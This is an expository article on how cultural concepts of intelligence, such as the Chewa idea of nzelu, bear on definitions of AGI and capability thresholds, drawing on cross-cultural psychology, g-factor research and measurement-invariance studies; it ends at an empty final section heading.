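# Whose concept of intelligence do AGI definitions and capability thresholds use?

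## What does it mean to ask whose concept of intelligence a definition uses?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with broad abilities at or above a human level. Researchers, companies and lawmakers disagree about which abilities and which humans, partly because of an older disagreement about what intelligence is. Among the Chewa people of Zambia, a child who thinks quickly but whom adults cannot rely on to carry out an errand is not considered fully intelligent. In *Africanise early childhood education and care (ECEC) & cultural strengths*, the psychologist Robert Serpell (2019) describes asking parents whether cleverness or social responsibility mattered more in *nzelu*, the nearest Chewa word to "intelligence". They most often answered that you cannot have one without the other. Most definitions of AGI do not require this kind of reliability, so a system that reasoned superbly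 but misled the people it worked for could still qualify.

To ask whose concept a definition uses is to ask which people's judgements about intelligence it reproduces. Those people might be villagers, psychologists who build mental tests, or a company's staff. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each circulate working definitions fitted to their own roadmaps and risk narratives. The choice of concept could change the date a forecaster gives for AGI and the dangers a safety team looks for.

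### Implicit and explicit theories

An implicit theory of intelligence is what ordinary people in a community think intelligence is. They seldom write it down, so researchers have to ask them or watch how they use the word. An explicit theory is a researcher's stated account, usually based on test data.

*Theories of Creativity in Music* describes a method that the American psychologist Robert Sternberg devised for studying implicit theories. Laypeople rated how characteristic various behaviours would be of an ideally intelligent person. Students then sorted the forty top-rated behaviours into piles that they thought likely to occur together in one person, and a statistical technique turned the piles into a map with a few dimensions. Because the map pools everyone's answers, it would not show whether two participants held incompatible views. Claims about what "the Chewa" or "Americans" think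 can hide the same kind of disagreement.

A simpler method is to ask people an open-ended question. In *Lay Definitions of Intelligence, Knowledge, and Memory*, Coane, Cipollini and colleagues (2023) asked 402 young adults in the United States what being intelligent meant to them, and knowledge featured heavily in the answers. In an earlier study the paper reviews, the behaviours that laypeople listed fell into problem solving, verbal ability and social competence (skill in understanding and dealing with other people). Mainstream mental tests concentrate on the first two, so the gap between implicit and explicit theories also exists within the societies that produced the tests.

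"Implicit theory of intelligence" has a second use, from the psychologist Carol Dweck's research on whether people think ability can change. As *Implicit theories and ability emotional intelligence* summarises it, "entity" theorists regard a trait as more or less fixed, while "incremental" theorists think effort and time can alter it. People's beliefs about what intelligence includes are independent of their beliefs about whether it can change. A mother who believes that intelligence includes responsibility may also believe that children are born with a set amount of intelligence, or that good upbringing produces it. Only her belief about what intelligence includes bears on what a definition of AGI should contain.

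### What the general factor is

Most explicit theories of intelligence start from a pattern in test scores. In the early twentieth century, Charles Spearman and others noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The general factor, or *g*, summarizes this pattern statistically. Researchers extract it by factor analysis, a method for finding a few unobserved quantities that could reproduce the correlations among many observed scores.

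Suppose a thousand people take three tests: continuing a series of numbers, vocabulary, and repeating back a string of digits. A correlation of 0 means two sets of scores have no linear relation, and 1 means they have a perfect positive one. Suppose also that number series and vocabulary correlate at 0.56, number series and digits at 0.48, and vocabulary and digits at 0.42. If a single hidden factor accounts for all three figures, the correlation between any two tests should equal the product of their loadings, where a test's loading is its correlation with the factor. Loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 fit exactly, since 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 and 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. Squaring a test's loading gives the share of its variation associated with the factor, which here is 64, 49 and 36 per cent, or about half on average. The rest is specific to each test or is error.

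The fit proves little, because with three correlations and three unknown loadings, a solution will usually exist whatever produced the scores. With more tests, a single factor can fail to fit, but even a good fit doesn't establish the cause. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) repeats earlier critics' objection that a common cause is only one possible explanation of the pattern, and that many others would produce the same correlations. Schooling is an obvious candidate, because many of the tests draw on skills that Western schools teach. The paper also describes a more modest reading, in which *g* is merely shorthand for the correlations. The objection doesn't apply to that reading, and nothing about AGI definitions requires a stronger one.

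A factor can also summarise only what the testers chose to measure. If we add a fourth score to the example, the neighbours' rating of how reliably each person carries out an errand, and it correlates at 0.08, 0.07 and 0.06 with the three tests, its loading is 0.1. A psychologist looking for good measures of *g* would drop this rating, but a Chewa parent would keep it. More calculation can't settle this, because they disagree about whether carrying out errands reliably is part of intelligence.

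The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory sorts the abilities that Western mental tests measure into layers. Raymond Cattell and John Horn distinguished fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, from crystallized intelligence, the knowledge a person has accumulated. John Carroll surveyed factor-analytic studies from 1925 to 1987 and proposed three levels, with narrow abilities at the bottom, broad ones in the middle, and general intelligence at the top. *Towards a Model of Valued Human Cognitive Abilities* (Oppong, 2020) lists the eight broad abilities with a typical task for each.

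| Broad ability | What it covers | Typical task |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Reasoning, planning, solving abstract problems | Number series |
| Crystallized intelligence | Cultural knowledge, from school and elsewhere | Vocabulary |
| Short-term memory | Holding a little information for a short time | Memory span |
| Visual processing | Perceiving and manipulating images | Spatial relations |
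| Auditory processing | Analysing sounds and sound patterns | Telling speech sounds apart |
| Long-term memory and retrieval | Storing information and recalling it fluently | Word fluency |
| Processing speed | Doing easy, practised tasks fast | Perceptual speed |
| Reaction and decision speed | Making elementary responses fast | Simple reaction task |

Two of the eight abilities in Carroll's scheme concern speed, and none concerns how a person treats others. Oppong objects that Carroll's data came overwhelmingly from outside Africa and included no black African samples. This limits how far anyone can generalise the scheme, but it does not make the abilities spurious. Oppong keeps all eight in an African model that adds wisdom and socio-emotional competence. That model is preliminary and rests on three field studies.

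Some psychologists reject the top layer outright. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* quotes Alison Gopnik of the University of California, Berkeley, as saying that there is no such thing as general intelligence, "artificial or natural". She argues that one ability can come at the expense of another: young children learn quickly and flexibly, and for the same reason plan badly. Her view is compatible with the modest reading of *g*, which describes differences between people and doesn't imply that any of them has an all-purpose mechanism. But it is a reason for caution in applying *g* to machines, because an AI system with a large vocabulary may not be able to plan, even though vocabulary and planning are correlated among humans.

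### Where the term AGI came from

The first known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence", in Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), set a standard of industrial and military usefulness rather than performance on mental tests. Gubrud was worried about arms races, and used "advanced artificial general intelligence" to mean systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and are "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind.

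The phrase caught on by a separate route. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel recalls that in about 2002 he was editing a book with Cassio Pennachin and looking for a less controversial title than the provisional "Real AI". Shane Legg, an AI researcher who had worked for Goertzel, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-authored, dates the suggestion to 2001 and adds that Legg did not know of Gubrud's article. Goertzel considers the term's echo of the *g* factor a strength, but concedes that no real system is totally general and that nobody has a totally clear idea what "intelligence" means. AGI therefore draws on two ideas, the work that a human mind would otherwise have to do and the psychologists' general factor, and neither includes social responsibility.

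### Why the choice of concept involves values

Philosophers call a concept "thick" when it both describes and evaluates. Someone who calls a sailor "courageous" describes how the sailor behaved in danger and also praises that behaviour. By contrast, "tall" only describes, and "good" mostly evaluates. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues classify intelligence as a thick concept, like health and well-being, and argue that AGI is thick as a result. On their account, deciding what counts as intelligence or AGI requires deciding which behaviour is worth having.

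*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) takes a more radical position, treating general intelligence as a thick evaluation of how a system behaves in a context rather than a property inside the system. Serpell had reached a similar view through Chewa usage. In a 1993 book quoted in Hunger for Culture's *Intelligence and Schooling*, Serpell calls intelligence a quality of behaviour, "how people behave, not something they have".

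Making AGI a technical term may not free it from value judgements. An engineer might argue that it could, since physicists took "work" and "force" from ordinary speech and gave them exact meanings that imply no praise, and a definition of AGI could likewise serve only to let people compare systems. Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* framework is an attempt of this kind, but Blili-Hamelin and colleagues find that its creators soon make value judgements by preferring tasks that people value for more than economic reasons and leaving out physical tasks without explaining why. The comparison with physics is also weak because the praise implied by "intelligence" is part of why investors and governments act on the word, and "force" has no such effect.

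However, a definition of AGI does not have to include social responsibility just because intelligence is a thick concept. Someone who wants to know which jobs a system could take over has a legitimate reason to leave it out.

The Chewa and the engineers may also be talking about different things. Hunger for Culture notes that Serpell warned against treating *nzelu* as equivalent to the English "intelligence", and some of the apparent conflict certainly comes from translation. Even so, people who hear that a machine has reached human-level intelligence will understand the claim through their own implicit theory of intelligence, and may credit the machine with good judgement or trustworthiness that nobody tested.

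### Definitions, tests and thresholds

A definition states what would count as AGI. A test is a procedure that yields a score. A capability threshold is a level of ability or computing power at which a company policy or a law requires extra safeguards. Each can exist without the others. Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, is a test without a definition behind it. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Turing substituted it for the question of whether machines can think because the concept was hard to define. Burnell and colleagues instead start with a list of ten cognitive faculties. They propose tasks for each, give the same tasks to people, and plot the system's profile against the human scores.

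Parts of a concept can be lost between one stage and the next. Social cognition is among the ten faculties, but Burnell and colleagues report large gaps in the available tests for it, as they do for attention, learning and metacognition (a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking). A threshold may also involve no concept of intelligence at all. Legislators who set one in units of computing power need only assume that more computing brings more danger, so the absence of social responsibility from such a rule is weak evidence of cultural bias.

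### Five choices

A concept of intelligence enters a definition, or the test that stands in for it, through five choices.

1. Which abilities count. OpenAI's charter, which Blili-Hamelin and colleagues quote, counts whatever it takes to do most economically valuable work. Burnell and colleagues count social cognition, but they set propensities apart for separate evaluation. A propensity is what a system tends to do, as opposed to what it is able to do, and much of what Chewa parents mean by responsibility is of this kind: a child who could run the errand and wanders off has the ability. Social competence also differs from moral competence, the ability to recognise what is morally relevant and to judge and act on it for good reasons. A swindler needs plenty of the first. In the Akan thought of Ghana, as the philosopher Kwame Gyekye explains it in a passage that Oppong quotes, a person who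 cleverly manipulates others is not wise, however smart.

2. How much each ability weighs. Take a system that scores 95 out of 100 on reasoning and 20 on social judgement. With equal weights it averages 57.5. With nine-tenths of the weight on reasoning it gets 87.5, and if the weakest score decides, it gets 20. All three scorers could truthfully say that they had included social judgement.

3. Which people form the human baseline, the group whose scores the system has to match. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, on the ground that real-world tasks call for knowledge that schooling typically hones. An adult who left a Zambian village school after seventh grade would fall outside it, whatever the neighbours thought of that person's *nzelu*.

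4. Whether the test assesses an individual or a group. A modern AI product may combine a model with tools and with calls to other AI systems, and Burnell and colleagues recommend evaluating the whole. They concede the awkward consequence that a model's apparent intelligence then depends on what surrounds it, as if a person grew cleverer on picking up a calculator. They would give the human participants the same access to tools, but the comparison is still with the scores of single people. Someone who thinks of intelligence as something a family or a work team shows together would want a team on the human side as well.

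5. What the test items contain. Two researchers can agree on the first four choices and still diverge here. Both may want to measure crystallized intelligence, and both may use vocabulary. One writes the items in English. The other does what Elena Grigorenko and colleagues did in Kenya, in a study that Oppong reviews, and asks children for synonyms of 33 words in Dholuo, the language of their homes. The ability has the same name on both score sheets, and the same child may come out strong on one and weak on the other.

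## What do people in different societies mean by intelligence?

In most societies that researchers have studied, people count both clear thinking and skill with other people as intelligence. Niu (2019), in *Intelligence in Worldwide Perspective*, reviews this research and concludes that cognitive and social-emotional competence are both part of a core concept shared around the world. On average, people in Asia, Africa and South America emphasise the social, emotional and moral aspects more than people in Western Europe and North America do. However, some of the evidence comes from very small interview studies, and views within a country often differ by schooling and occupation.

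### Four ways of asking

The simplest method is to ask people an open question. For *Global minds*, Elansary, Aleghfeli and colleagues (2026) interviewed 131 people raising children up to three years old in Brazil, Ghana, Guatemala, Hong Kong and Lebanon, and asked what it means to be a smart child. The answers show what comes to mind first, but not what people would exclude if pressed, because a mother who mentions only talking may also think that a smart child is kind.

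Sternberg's method of having laypeople rate behaviours against an ideal person gives numbers that are easier to compare. Experts would not necessarily do better, since Sternberg remarks that most psychologists would have no answer if asked what made Solomon wise or Picasso creative. The drawback of the method is that people can rate only the behaviours they are given. A list compiled in an American city will omit carrying out errands unless someone there thought to include it.

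In a third method, called a semantic differential, researchers ask people to place a word between opposite adjectives. In work published in the early 1970s, the psychologist Mallory Wober did this in Uganda with *obugezi*, the Baganda's nearest word to "intelligence", using pairs such as "slow" and "fast". People don't have to define an abstract word, but the researcher chooses the adjectives, and an adjective can have several senses.

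Serpell's team worked out the meaning of *nzelu* from how Chewa adults talked about local children they knew well, without using definitions. In repeated interviews, the team asked *Wanzelu ndani?*, or "Who has *nzelu*?" This method comes closest to everyday use of the word, but it is also the hardest to standardise because every village has different children.

### What translation can get wrong

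All four methods depend on finding the right word, but often no exact match exists. *Nzelu* covers what English divides between intelligence, skill and wisdom. Chewa parents seem to have added good judgement to the concept if we compare *nzelu* with "intelligence" alone, but the difference is much smaller if we include all three English words, since English speakers also expect good judgement of a wise person. An English-speaking father who says that his daughter is bright but has no sense may be making the same complaint as a Chewa father who says that his daughter is clever but lacks *nzelu*. Someone who bases a definition of AGI on the word "intelligence" therefore leaves out part of what *nzelu* requires, perhaps without disagreeing with Chewa parents about anything.

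Serpell glosses the Chewa term *-mvela* as both attentiveness and obedience. An English summary that keeps only "obedience" makes the concept look more authoritarian and less intellectual than it is. To carry out an instruction, a child has to listen to it, understand it and remember it, so the term covers some of what an English-speaking psychologist would call cognition.

Ambiguity in English can also distort a study. *Dimensions of wisdom perception across twelve countries on five continents* (Rudnev, Barrett and colleagues, 2024), which reports a survey about wisdom run in eleven languages, found that "understanding" can mean either grasping information or sympathising with someone, and that the nearest Chinese term works differently. Rudnev and colleagues used back-translation, in which a second translator turns the text back into English for comparison with the original. This catches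 wrong words but is less good at catching a correct word that has an extra meaning, because the second translator may choose the English sense that fits. They therefore also had specialists discuss the key terms until they agreed.

### Cleverness and responsibility in Zambia

Serpell concluded that the Chewa concept of *nzelu* combines cognitive alacrity (quickness of mind) with social responsibility. The Chewa terms for these are *-chenjela* (cleverness) and *-tumikila* (responsibility). Within responsibility, Serpell distinguished attentiveness and obedience from trustworthiness and cooperativeness. Kaani and Machila interviewed eight Tonga parents for *The Conceptualizations of Intelligence Among the Tonga People of Southern Zambia* (2022) and arrived at nearly the same scheme.

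| Chewa | Tonga | Approximate meaning |
|---|---|---|
| *-chenjela* | *kucenjela* | Being clever |
| *-tumikila* | *kutumika* | Being responsible |
| *-mvela* | *kumvwa* | Being attentive and following instructions |
| *-khulupilika* | *kusyomeka* | Being trustworthy |

The match is less impressive than it looks. Chewa and Tonga are both Bantu languages, and three of the four pairs are visibly related words, so the two communities may have inherited the grouping along with the vocabulary. The sample of eight parents is also very small. But Tonga has separate words for cognition (*maanu*) and wisdom (*busongo*), and the parents drew on both in describing intelligent behaviour, so a missing word for wisdom cannot explain why they included responsibility.

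For *The concept of intelligence among the Lozi people of Zambia's Western Province* (2014), Simatende interviewed traditional leaders, women and young people about *ngana*, the Lozi word for intelligence. They mentioned surviving on one's own, respecting and obeying elders, doing tasks beyond one's age, listening, knowledge, and grasping ideas quickly. Simatende concluded that the Lozi concept is broader and more focused on social responsibility than what school tests measure. However, most of the informants were people with authority, who have an interest in counting obedience as intelligence, and Lozi teenagers might have given it less weight.

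Lozi speakers also distinguish the intelligence a child is born with (*ngana tanu*) from the intelligence a child acquires (*ngana takuwanina*). *Identifying indigenous conceptions and assessment criteria of intelligence*, Simatende's later study of Zambia's seven major language groups, reports that Bemba has its own terms for this distinction. On this view, even inborn intelligence needs a suitable upbringing to bring it out, so a Lozi parent would not fit neatly into either of Dweck's groups, people who think ability is fixed and people who think effort can change it.

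Communities outside Zambia also value social responsibility. *Respect is an Investment* (Jukes, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2018) cites studies going back to 1938 as evidence that African communities value respect, obedience and cooperativeness, including Pierre Dasen's work with the Baoulé of Côte d'Ivoire and Grigorenko's with the Luo of Kenya. In Kokwet, a community in western Kenya, Charles Super and Sara Harkness found that adults used the word *ngom* to describe children who were responsible, verbally quick, fast to understand complex matters and good at managing their relations with others. Abaluyia mothers, also in Kenya, judge a child's development partly by whether the child can give and receive help. Serpell's *Participatory Appropriation and the Cultivation of Nurturance* takes this example from the anthropologist Thomas Weisner, who suggested that an American parent might look instead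 at whether the child knows the alphabet.

Most of these studies were about children, whereas Sternberg's American participants rated an ideal person. Adults anywhere are likely to want more obedience from a seven-year-old than from a colleague, so comparing the results directly probably exaggerates the difference between African and American concepts of intelligence.

### Speed

Two of the eight broad abilities in Carroll's scheme are forms of speed. In *Human Abilities*, Sternberg and Kaufman give mental speed as an example of a Western emphasis that not all cultures share. Wober's study in Uganda partly supports this. Baganda villagers placed *obugezi* nearer to "slow" than to "fast", but Baganda schoolteachers in town placed it nearer to "fast".

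According to Jukes and colleagues' summary of the finding, rural Ugandans associated intelligence with being slow, careful and active. The villagers were not necessarily praising slow thinking, since "careful" suggests someone who does not rush into a decision but might think very fast. A scale from slow to fast cannot separate how quickly people think from how readily they act on their thoughts. Ugandans may also have reason to distrust quickness, because cleverness there has overtones of cheekiness and cunning.

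African communities differ in how much they value quickness. Kokwet adults admired children who understood complex matters quickly, Simatende's informants included swiftness in grasping ideas, and alacrity is half of *nzelu*. But M. O. A. Durojaiye found that the Yoruba of Nigeria emphasize listening deeply and seeing every aspect of an issue in its context, which takes time. Chewa parents deny that a quick mind is enough, and many Europeans would agree.

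### The United States and China

In Sternberg and colleagues' 1981 study, social competence was one of the three factors in American laypeople's answers, so a definition of AGI that leaves it out departs from both ordinary American and Chewa usage. It is less clear whether American usage also includes responsibility, since "social competence" can mean handling people well or treating them well.

*On Human Intelligence* compares the American results with Shih-ying Yang and Sternberg's 1997 study of Chinese people in Taiwan. Two of the five factors in the Taiwanese answers were intellectual self-assertion and intellectual self-effacement, which roughly mean showing one's ability and playing it down. Neither matches any of the three American factors. Both concern how a person displays intelligence around other people, which an ability test taken alone cannot measure.

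A 1994 study by M. J. Chen, however, found quite different factors in Chinese people's conceptions of intelligence: nonverbal reasoning, verbal reasoning and rote memory. All three would fit in a Western test battery. *On Human Intelligence* suggests that the two studies' results may differ because they sampled different groups of Chinese people, used different methods or were done at different times. Citing only the Taiwanese study as "the Chinese view" means choosing the result that differs most from the American one.

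Emotion is prominent again in more recent interviews in mainland China. In *Perspectives on early childhood development in China*, parents, grandparents and teachers in four places, including the cities of Hangzhou and Taiyuan, described an intelligent child under six. They named skills of every kind, but emotional intelligence most often. Professionals in the same study proposed traditional Western cognitive skills such as categorisation and conservation (understanding that a quantity stays the same when its shape changes). China thus shows the same gap between experts and laypeople as the United States.

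Writers often trace Asian concepts of intelligence to religious and philosophical traditions. According to *Cultural Perceptions of Human Intelligence* (2014), an intelligent person in the Confucian tradition spends a lifetime building character and acquiring knowledge, while an intelligent person in the Taoist tradition is perceptive and responds well to changing circumstances. In Buddhist philosophy, good character is a condition of thinking well, because selfishness and bad temper interfere with learning.

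These texts are weak evidence of what people think now. Schools in China had dropped Confucian teaching by 1919, and *Cultural Perceptions of Human Intelligence* describes it as surviving only in popular consciousness and daily routine. The texts also describe an ideal sage, and we can infer little from that about which children a grandmother in Taiyuan would call clever.

### What caregivers in five places had in common

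Elansary and colleagues gave families at all five sites the same kind of interview, so their results allow a more direct comparison. The table shows which signs of a smart child the researchers identified as themes at each site.

| Sign of a smart child | Brazil | Ghana | Guatemala | Hong Kong | Lebanon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communicating | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Letters, numbers, shapes or colours | | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
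| Quick understanding, memory, problem solving | | | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Walking and other motor skills | Yes | Yes | Yes | | |
| Looking after oneself | Yes | Yes | | | |
| Recognising and greeting people | | | Yes | Yes | |
| Play and creativity | Yes | | | | |
| Physical health and growth | | Yes | | | |
| Responsibility | | Yes | | | |

Communication is the only sign of intelligence that appears everywhere, and early school skills are the next most common. Verbal ability is also a factor in the American ratings, and Kokwet adults valued it. This ability is probably the best candidate for a trait that nearly everyone includes in intelligence, and Western tests measure it.

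The shared category still covers some variety. When the researchers asked why it was important to talk to young children, caregivers everywhere mentioned learning the language and building a close relationship. Only caregivers in Ghana stressed that a child who understands can follow instructions. One mother from the Dagomba, a people of northern Ghana, explained that her 17-month-old son could then run errands for her, such as fetching water.

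Caregivers described responsibility as a sign of intelligence only in Ghana, where they spoke of smart children washing dishes and sweeping the compound. This agrees with the Zambian studies, but the Ghanaian caregivers did not treat responsibility as an alternative to school skills. One mother said that a smart child could write the English alphabet and numbers.

Caregivers at all five sites thought it was their job to teach social and emotional skills, including politeness and care for others. So a Brazilian or Lebanese mother may want a considerate child just as much as a Ghanaian mother wants a responsible one, without treating consideration as a sign of being smart. Some of the difference between societies is about what the word "smart" covers, and people who disagree about that can still agree about how to behave. Similarly, someone could accept that an AI system is intelligent and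 still think it badly deficient because it lies.

The study has clear limits. Its interviews date from 2016 and 2017, and the researchers recruited people who were easy to reach. Questions about judgement or moral conduct hardly arise with children so young. In Ghana, 19 of the 30 caregivers had less than a primary education, while 17 of the 30 in Hong Kong had at least four years of education after secondary school. Readers therefore cannot use the table to separate the effect of living in Ghana from the effect of having had little schooling.

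### Wisdom in twelve countries

The largest comparison concerns wisdom, which English speakers distinguish from intelligence and Chewa speakers include in *nzelu*. Rudnev and colleagues surveyed about 2,700 people in 16 groups, including university students in Canada and Peru, Meitei people in India, and speakers of Zulu and Sepedi in South Africa. Participants imagined ten people, among them a scientist, a teacher, a politician, a 12-year-old and themselves, each facing a difficult choice with no clear right answer. They compared one of the ten with the others on 19 ways of approaching the choice, such as thinking logically or caring for others' feelings, and then rated how wise each person was.

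Rudnev and colleagues dropped three of the 19 items and reduced the rest to two dimensions by factor analysis, the method used to derive *g*. The first, reflective orientation, includes thinking before acting, thinking logically, applying past experience and controlling one's emotions. The second, socio-emotional awareness, includes caring about others' feelings, considering their perspectives and recognising that one might be wrong. They grouped the samples into eight regions and found the same two dimensions in all of them, although they had expected cultures to differ in these dimensions.

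Participants' ratings of wisdom correlated more strongly with reflection (0.47) than with socio-emotional awareness (0.23). In a statistical model that included both, awareness had a small negative effect, meaning that of two equally reflective people, participants tended to rate the more socially and emotionally aware one as slightly less wise. For example, they rated the scientist wiser than the teacher, although they saw the two as similarly reflective and the teacher as more aware of others.

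This happens because the two dimensions overlap. Participants usually thought that reflective people were also caring, and the dimensions correlated at 0.69. If only reflection mattered for wisdom, awareness would still correlate with wisdom at about 0.69 × 0.47, or 0.32, because it accompanies reflection. The actual correlation is 0.23, so awareness has a slightly negative effect once we allow for reflection, although caring people are still rated wiser on average. The negative effect was strongest for people whom participants considered unreflective. For highly reflective people the effect was slightly positive, so the highest ratings went to people with both qualities. Chewa parents who say that cleverness and responsibility must go together are making a similar judgement, although most of them would probably not put reflection so far ahead.

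The separate effect of awareness was statistically indistinguishable from zero in North America, South America and Morocco, and negative in the other five regions (China, India, South Africa, Slovakia, and Japan and South Korea taken together). These results conflict with the common generalisation that individualist societies prize analysis and collectivist societies prize sensitivity to others, which predicts that awareness would count for more outside the West.

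Cultures differed more over who was socially aware than over who was reflective. The average correlation between regions' rankings of the ten people was 0.97 for reflectiveness and 0.81 for socio-emotional awareness. Rudnev and colleagues suggest that local norms may govern how people show care, while logic and self-control look much the same everywhere. A few items also worked differently from place to place. For example, the connection between attention to nature or divinity and socio-emotional awareness was unusually variable, and the Meitei, Zulu and Sepedi samples stood out.

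Rudnev and colleagues acknowledge that using a fixed questionnaire may have made answers more alike. The researchers chose its 19 characteristics from existing accounts of wisdom, and participants could not add others. The qualities people think of also depend on the situation. A hard decision with no right answer leads people to think about reflection, whereas Chewa parents deciding which child to send for water think about reliability. The study is good evidence that people in many cultures recognise the same two broad qualities, but weaker evidence that they would weigh them in the same way when judging intelligence in daily life.

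In the wisdom survey, control of emotions was associated with logical thinking. *How Does the Mind Grow?* asked adults in Australia, Japan, Mexico, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States when various mental capacities first emerge. In every country, participants grouped self-restraint with reasoning and beliefs, as capacities that develop later than seeing, fear or hunger. Neither study asked about intelligence, but together they suggest that people in many places connect good thinking with self-control. Carroll's eight broad abilities do not include self-control.

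### Disagreement within societies

Wober's villagers and teachers were all Baganda, yet they placed the same word towards opposite ends of the scale. Jukes and colleagues found a similar division in Mtwara, a farming region in southern Tanzania. They asked which social and emotional competencies young children need, holding group discussions with 61 men and 34 women at four rural schools and also consulting teachers and pupils. Participants emphasised respect, obedience and attentive listening more than international frameworks do. Teachers valued curiosity, self-direction and self-belief more than parents did, and people regarded these qualities as most important for success at school. Because the question was about desirable competencies and did not mention intelligence, the study can only suggest why parents and teachers might use a word like *obugezi* differently.

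Jukes and colleagues also give an economic explanation for such differences. A family that lives by subsistence farming benefits from having many obedient children to work the land. Where people earn their living from knowledge, a family gains more by raising a few educated, independent children. If this is right, a community's concept of intelligence partly reflects how its members make a living, and will change when their livelihoods change. It would also explain why teachers, whose living depends on schooling, so often think of intelligence differently from the parents around them.

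Schooling and work cannot explain all of these differences. The Chinese participants who most often named emotional intelligence included teachers, and the Americans who counted social competence as part of intelligence were not subsistence farmers. In Baltimore in the 1990s, Abdeljalil Akkari and colleagues found that African-American teachers at inner-city schools were more inclined than European-American ones to believe that every child can learn. These teachers disagreed about who can become capable, not necessarily about what capability includes, but the finding shows that Americans do not share a single view of ability.

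School can also change what people mean when they apply a word for intelligence to themselves. In the 1980s, most children in the Chewa community that Serpell studied failed to qualify for secondary school, and most of those who failed blamed their own lack of *nzelu*. Adults there used the same word for children who were clever and could be trusted with an errand, and many of the children who failed could presumably be trusted with one.

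## Do ability tests measure the same thing across cultures?

The Chewa children who blamed their failure at school on a lack of *nzelu* may have been wrong. People can be mistaken about minds, including their own, so what a community believes about intelligence need not show what intelligence is. People can be mistaken about temperature too. A thermometer gives the same reading for a metal spoon and a wooden one lying beside it, but most people would say the metal one is colder. It feels colder because metal draws heat from the hand faster, which a survey of people's opinions would not have revealed.

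Warne and Burningham (2019), in *Spearman's g Found in 31 Non-Western Nations*, argue that only data on how people perform mental tasks can show what intelligence is, so research on implicit theories (people's beliefs about intelligence) cannot. If such beliefs counted as evidence, they say, widespread belief in elves and goblins would be evidence that supernatural beings exist. Hypothesis' *38 Matching Annotations* (2019), which contains Warne's notes on the paper, includes a remark by the psychologist Linda Gottfredson that lay beliefs can suggest hypotheses about intelligence but cannot confirm a theory of it.

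The objection is right about how minds work, since nobody can learn from Chewa usage whether reasoning and memory depend on a common mechanism. It is weaker on what to count as intelligence. People who believe in elves could be wrong about what exists, whereas a Chewa mother who says a clever but unreliable boy lacks *nzelu* may agree with a psychologist about everything the boy can and cannot do.

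### A general factor in 31 countries

Warne and Burningham's best evidence is a reanalysis of test scores that other researchers had collected in non-industrialised countries outside the West. Fradera (2018) explains in *New cross-cultural analysis suggests that "general intelligence" is a human universal* that they included only populations that were less than half White or European, and only data with at least four cognitive tasks. Most of the tasks came from standard intelligence tests. Others suited local conditions, such as a test of whether children would handle unfamiliar toys after seeing someone use them. In Utah Valley University's *UVU psychology research determines universality of intelligence*, Warne says he and Burningham deliberately looked where *g* would be least likely to appear if it were a Western trait.

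Warne and Burningham (2019) ran a factor analysis on each of 97 samples, covering 52,340 people in 31 non-Western countries, using two different rules for deciding how many factors to keep. When a sample produced several factors, they analysed the correlations among those factors to see whether a single "second-order" factor could summarise them. The first analysis produced a single factor in 71 samples, and the second produced a single second-order factor in 23 of the other 26. Of the remaining three samples, one produced several second-order factors under only one of the two rules, and two did not allow a second-order analysis. On average, the first factor accounted for 45.9 per cent of the variation in scores, which is similar to the figure for Western samples.

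Several of the datasets came from researchers, including Sternberg, who doubt that *g* exists or matters much. Warne finds these datasets especially persuasive because sceptics are the most likely to include tests that would produce a second factor. Their data also yielded *g*, with a few ambiguous exceptions. A separate study, *A Demonstration of The Positive Manifold of Cognitive Test Inter-correlations*, also found *g* among 217 adults in Ecuador who took 11 tests. All 55 correlations between pairs of tests were positive, and a single factor summarised them.

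This is strong evidence that the correlations *g* summarises appear nearly everywhere. The median sample had only 170 people, and in nearly two-thirds of the samples most participants were under 18. But small samples make results vary more, and these results were remarkably uniform.

The strength of a factor also depends on which tests the researchers choose. In one sample the first factor accounted for 86.3 per cent of the variation. According to Warne's notes, there were only four tests, three of them were written tests of verbal content, and all four correlated at 0.72 or more. With so few tests, and such similar ones, a very strong factor was almost inevitable. Replacing two of the verbal tests with clay modelling and route-finding would probably have produced a weaker factor in the same people.

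### Why a shared factor does not make scores comparable

Fradera points out that the general factor found in every dataset need not be the same one each time, although a shared factor is the obvious explanation. Even if it is the same, a test could be very unfair to a whole population and still produce *g* within it, because factor analysis works from correlations, which contain no information about averages. If everyone's vocabulary score in one country were ten points lower, every correlation there would stay the same.

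Psychologists check whether a test measures the same thing across cultures by testing for "measurement invariance", which means that scores relate to the underlying ability in the same way in each group. In the simplest version, a person's expected score is *a* + *b* × ability, where *a* is a starting level and *b* is how much the score rises with each unit of ability. Suppose *b* is 2 in two countries but *a* is 5 in the first and 1 in the second, perhaps because children in the first have seen such puzzles before. Two children with an ability of 10, one from each country, would have expected scores of 25 and 21. The test ranks children properly within each country, but comparing scores between the countries is misleading.

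Holding, Anum and colleagues (2016), in *Can we measure cognitive constructs consistently within and across cultures?*, found roughly this pattern. They adapted a set of tests for 786 children in Bangladesh, Ghana and Tanzania. One general factor fitted the intelligence and executive-function tests well, and *b* was equivalent across the three countries, but the scores were not fully comparable. The problem also arises within Europe. *Measurement invariance of a general cognitive performance measure across 27 European countries*, which also covers Israel, found differences in both *a* and *b* and advised researchers to stop comparing countries on the overall score.

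Warne and Burningham say that their results can't be used to compare the ability of different societies, and that cross-cultural research needs culturally appropriate tests. Their position is consistent with experiments showing that changing the test materials can greatly change a group's average score.

### Paper, wire and clay

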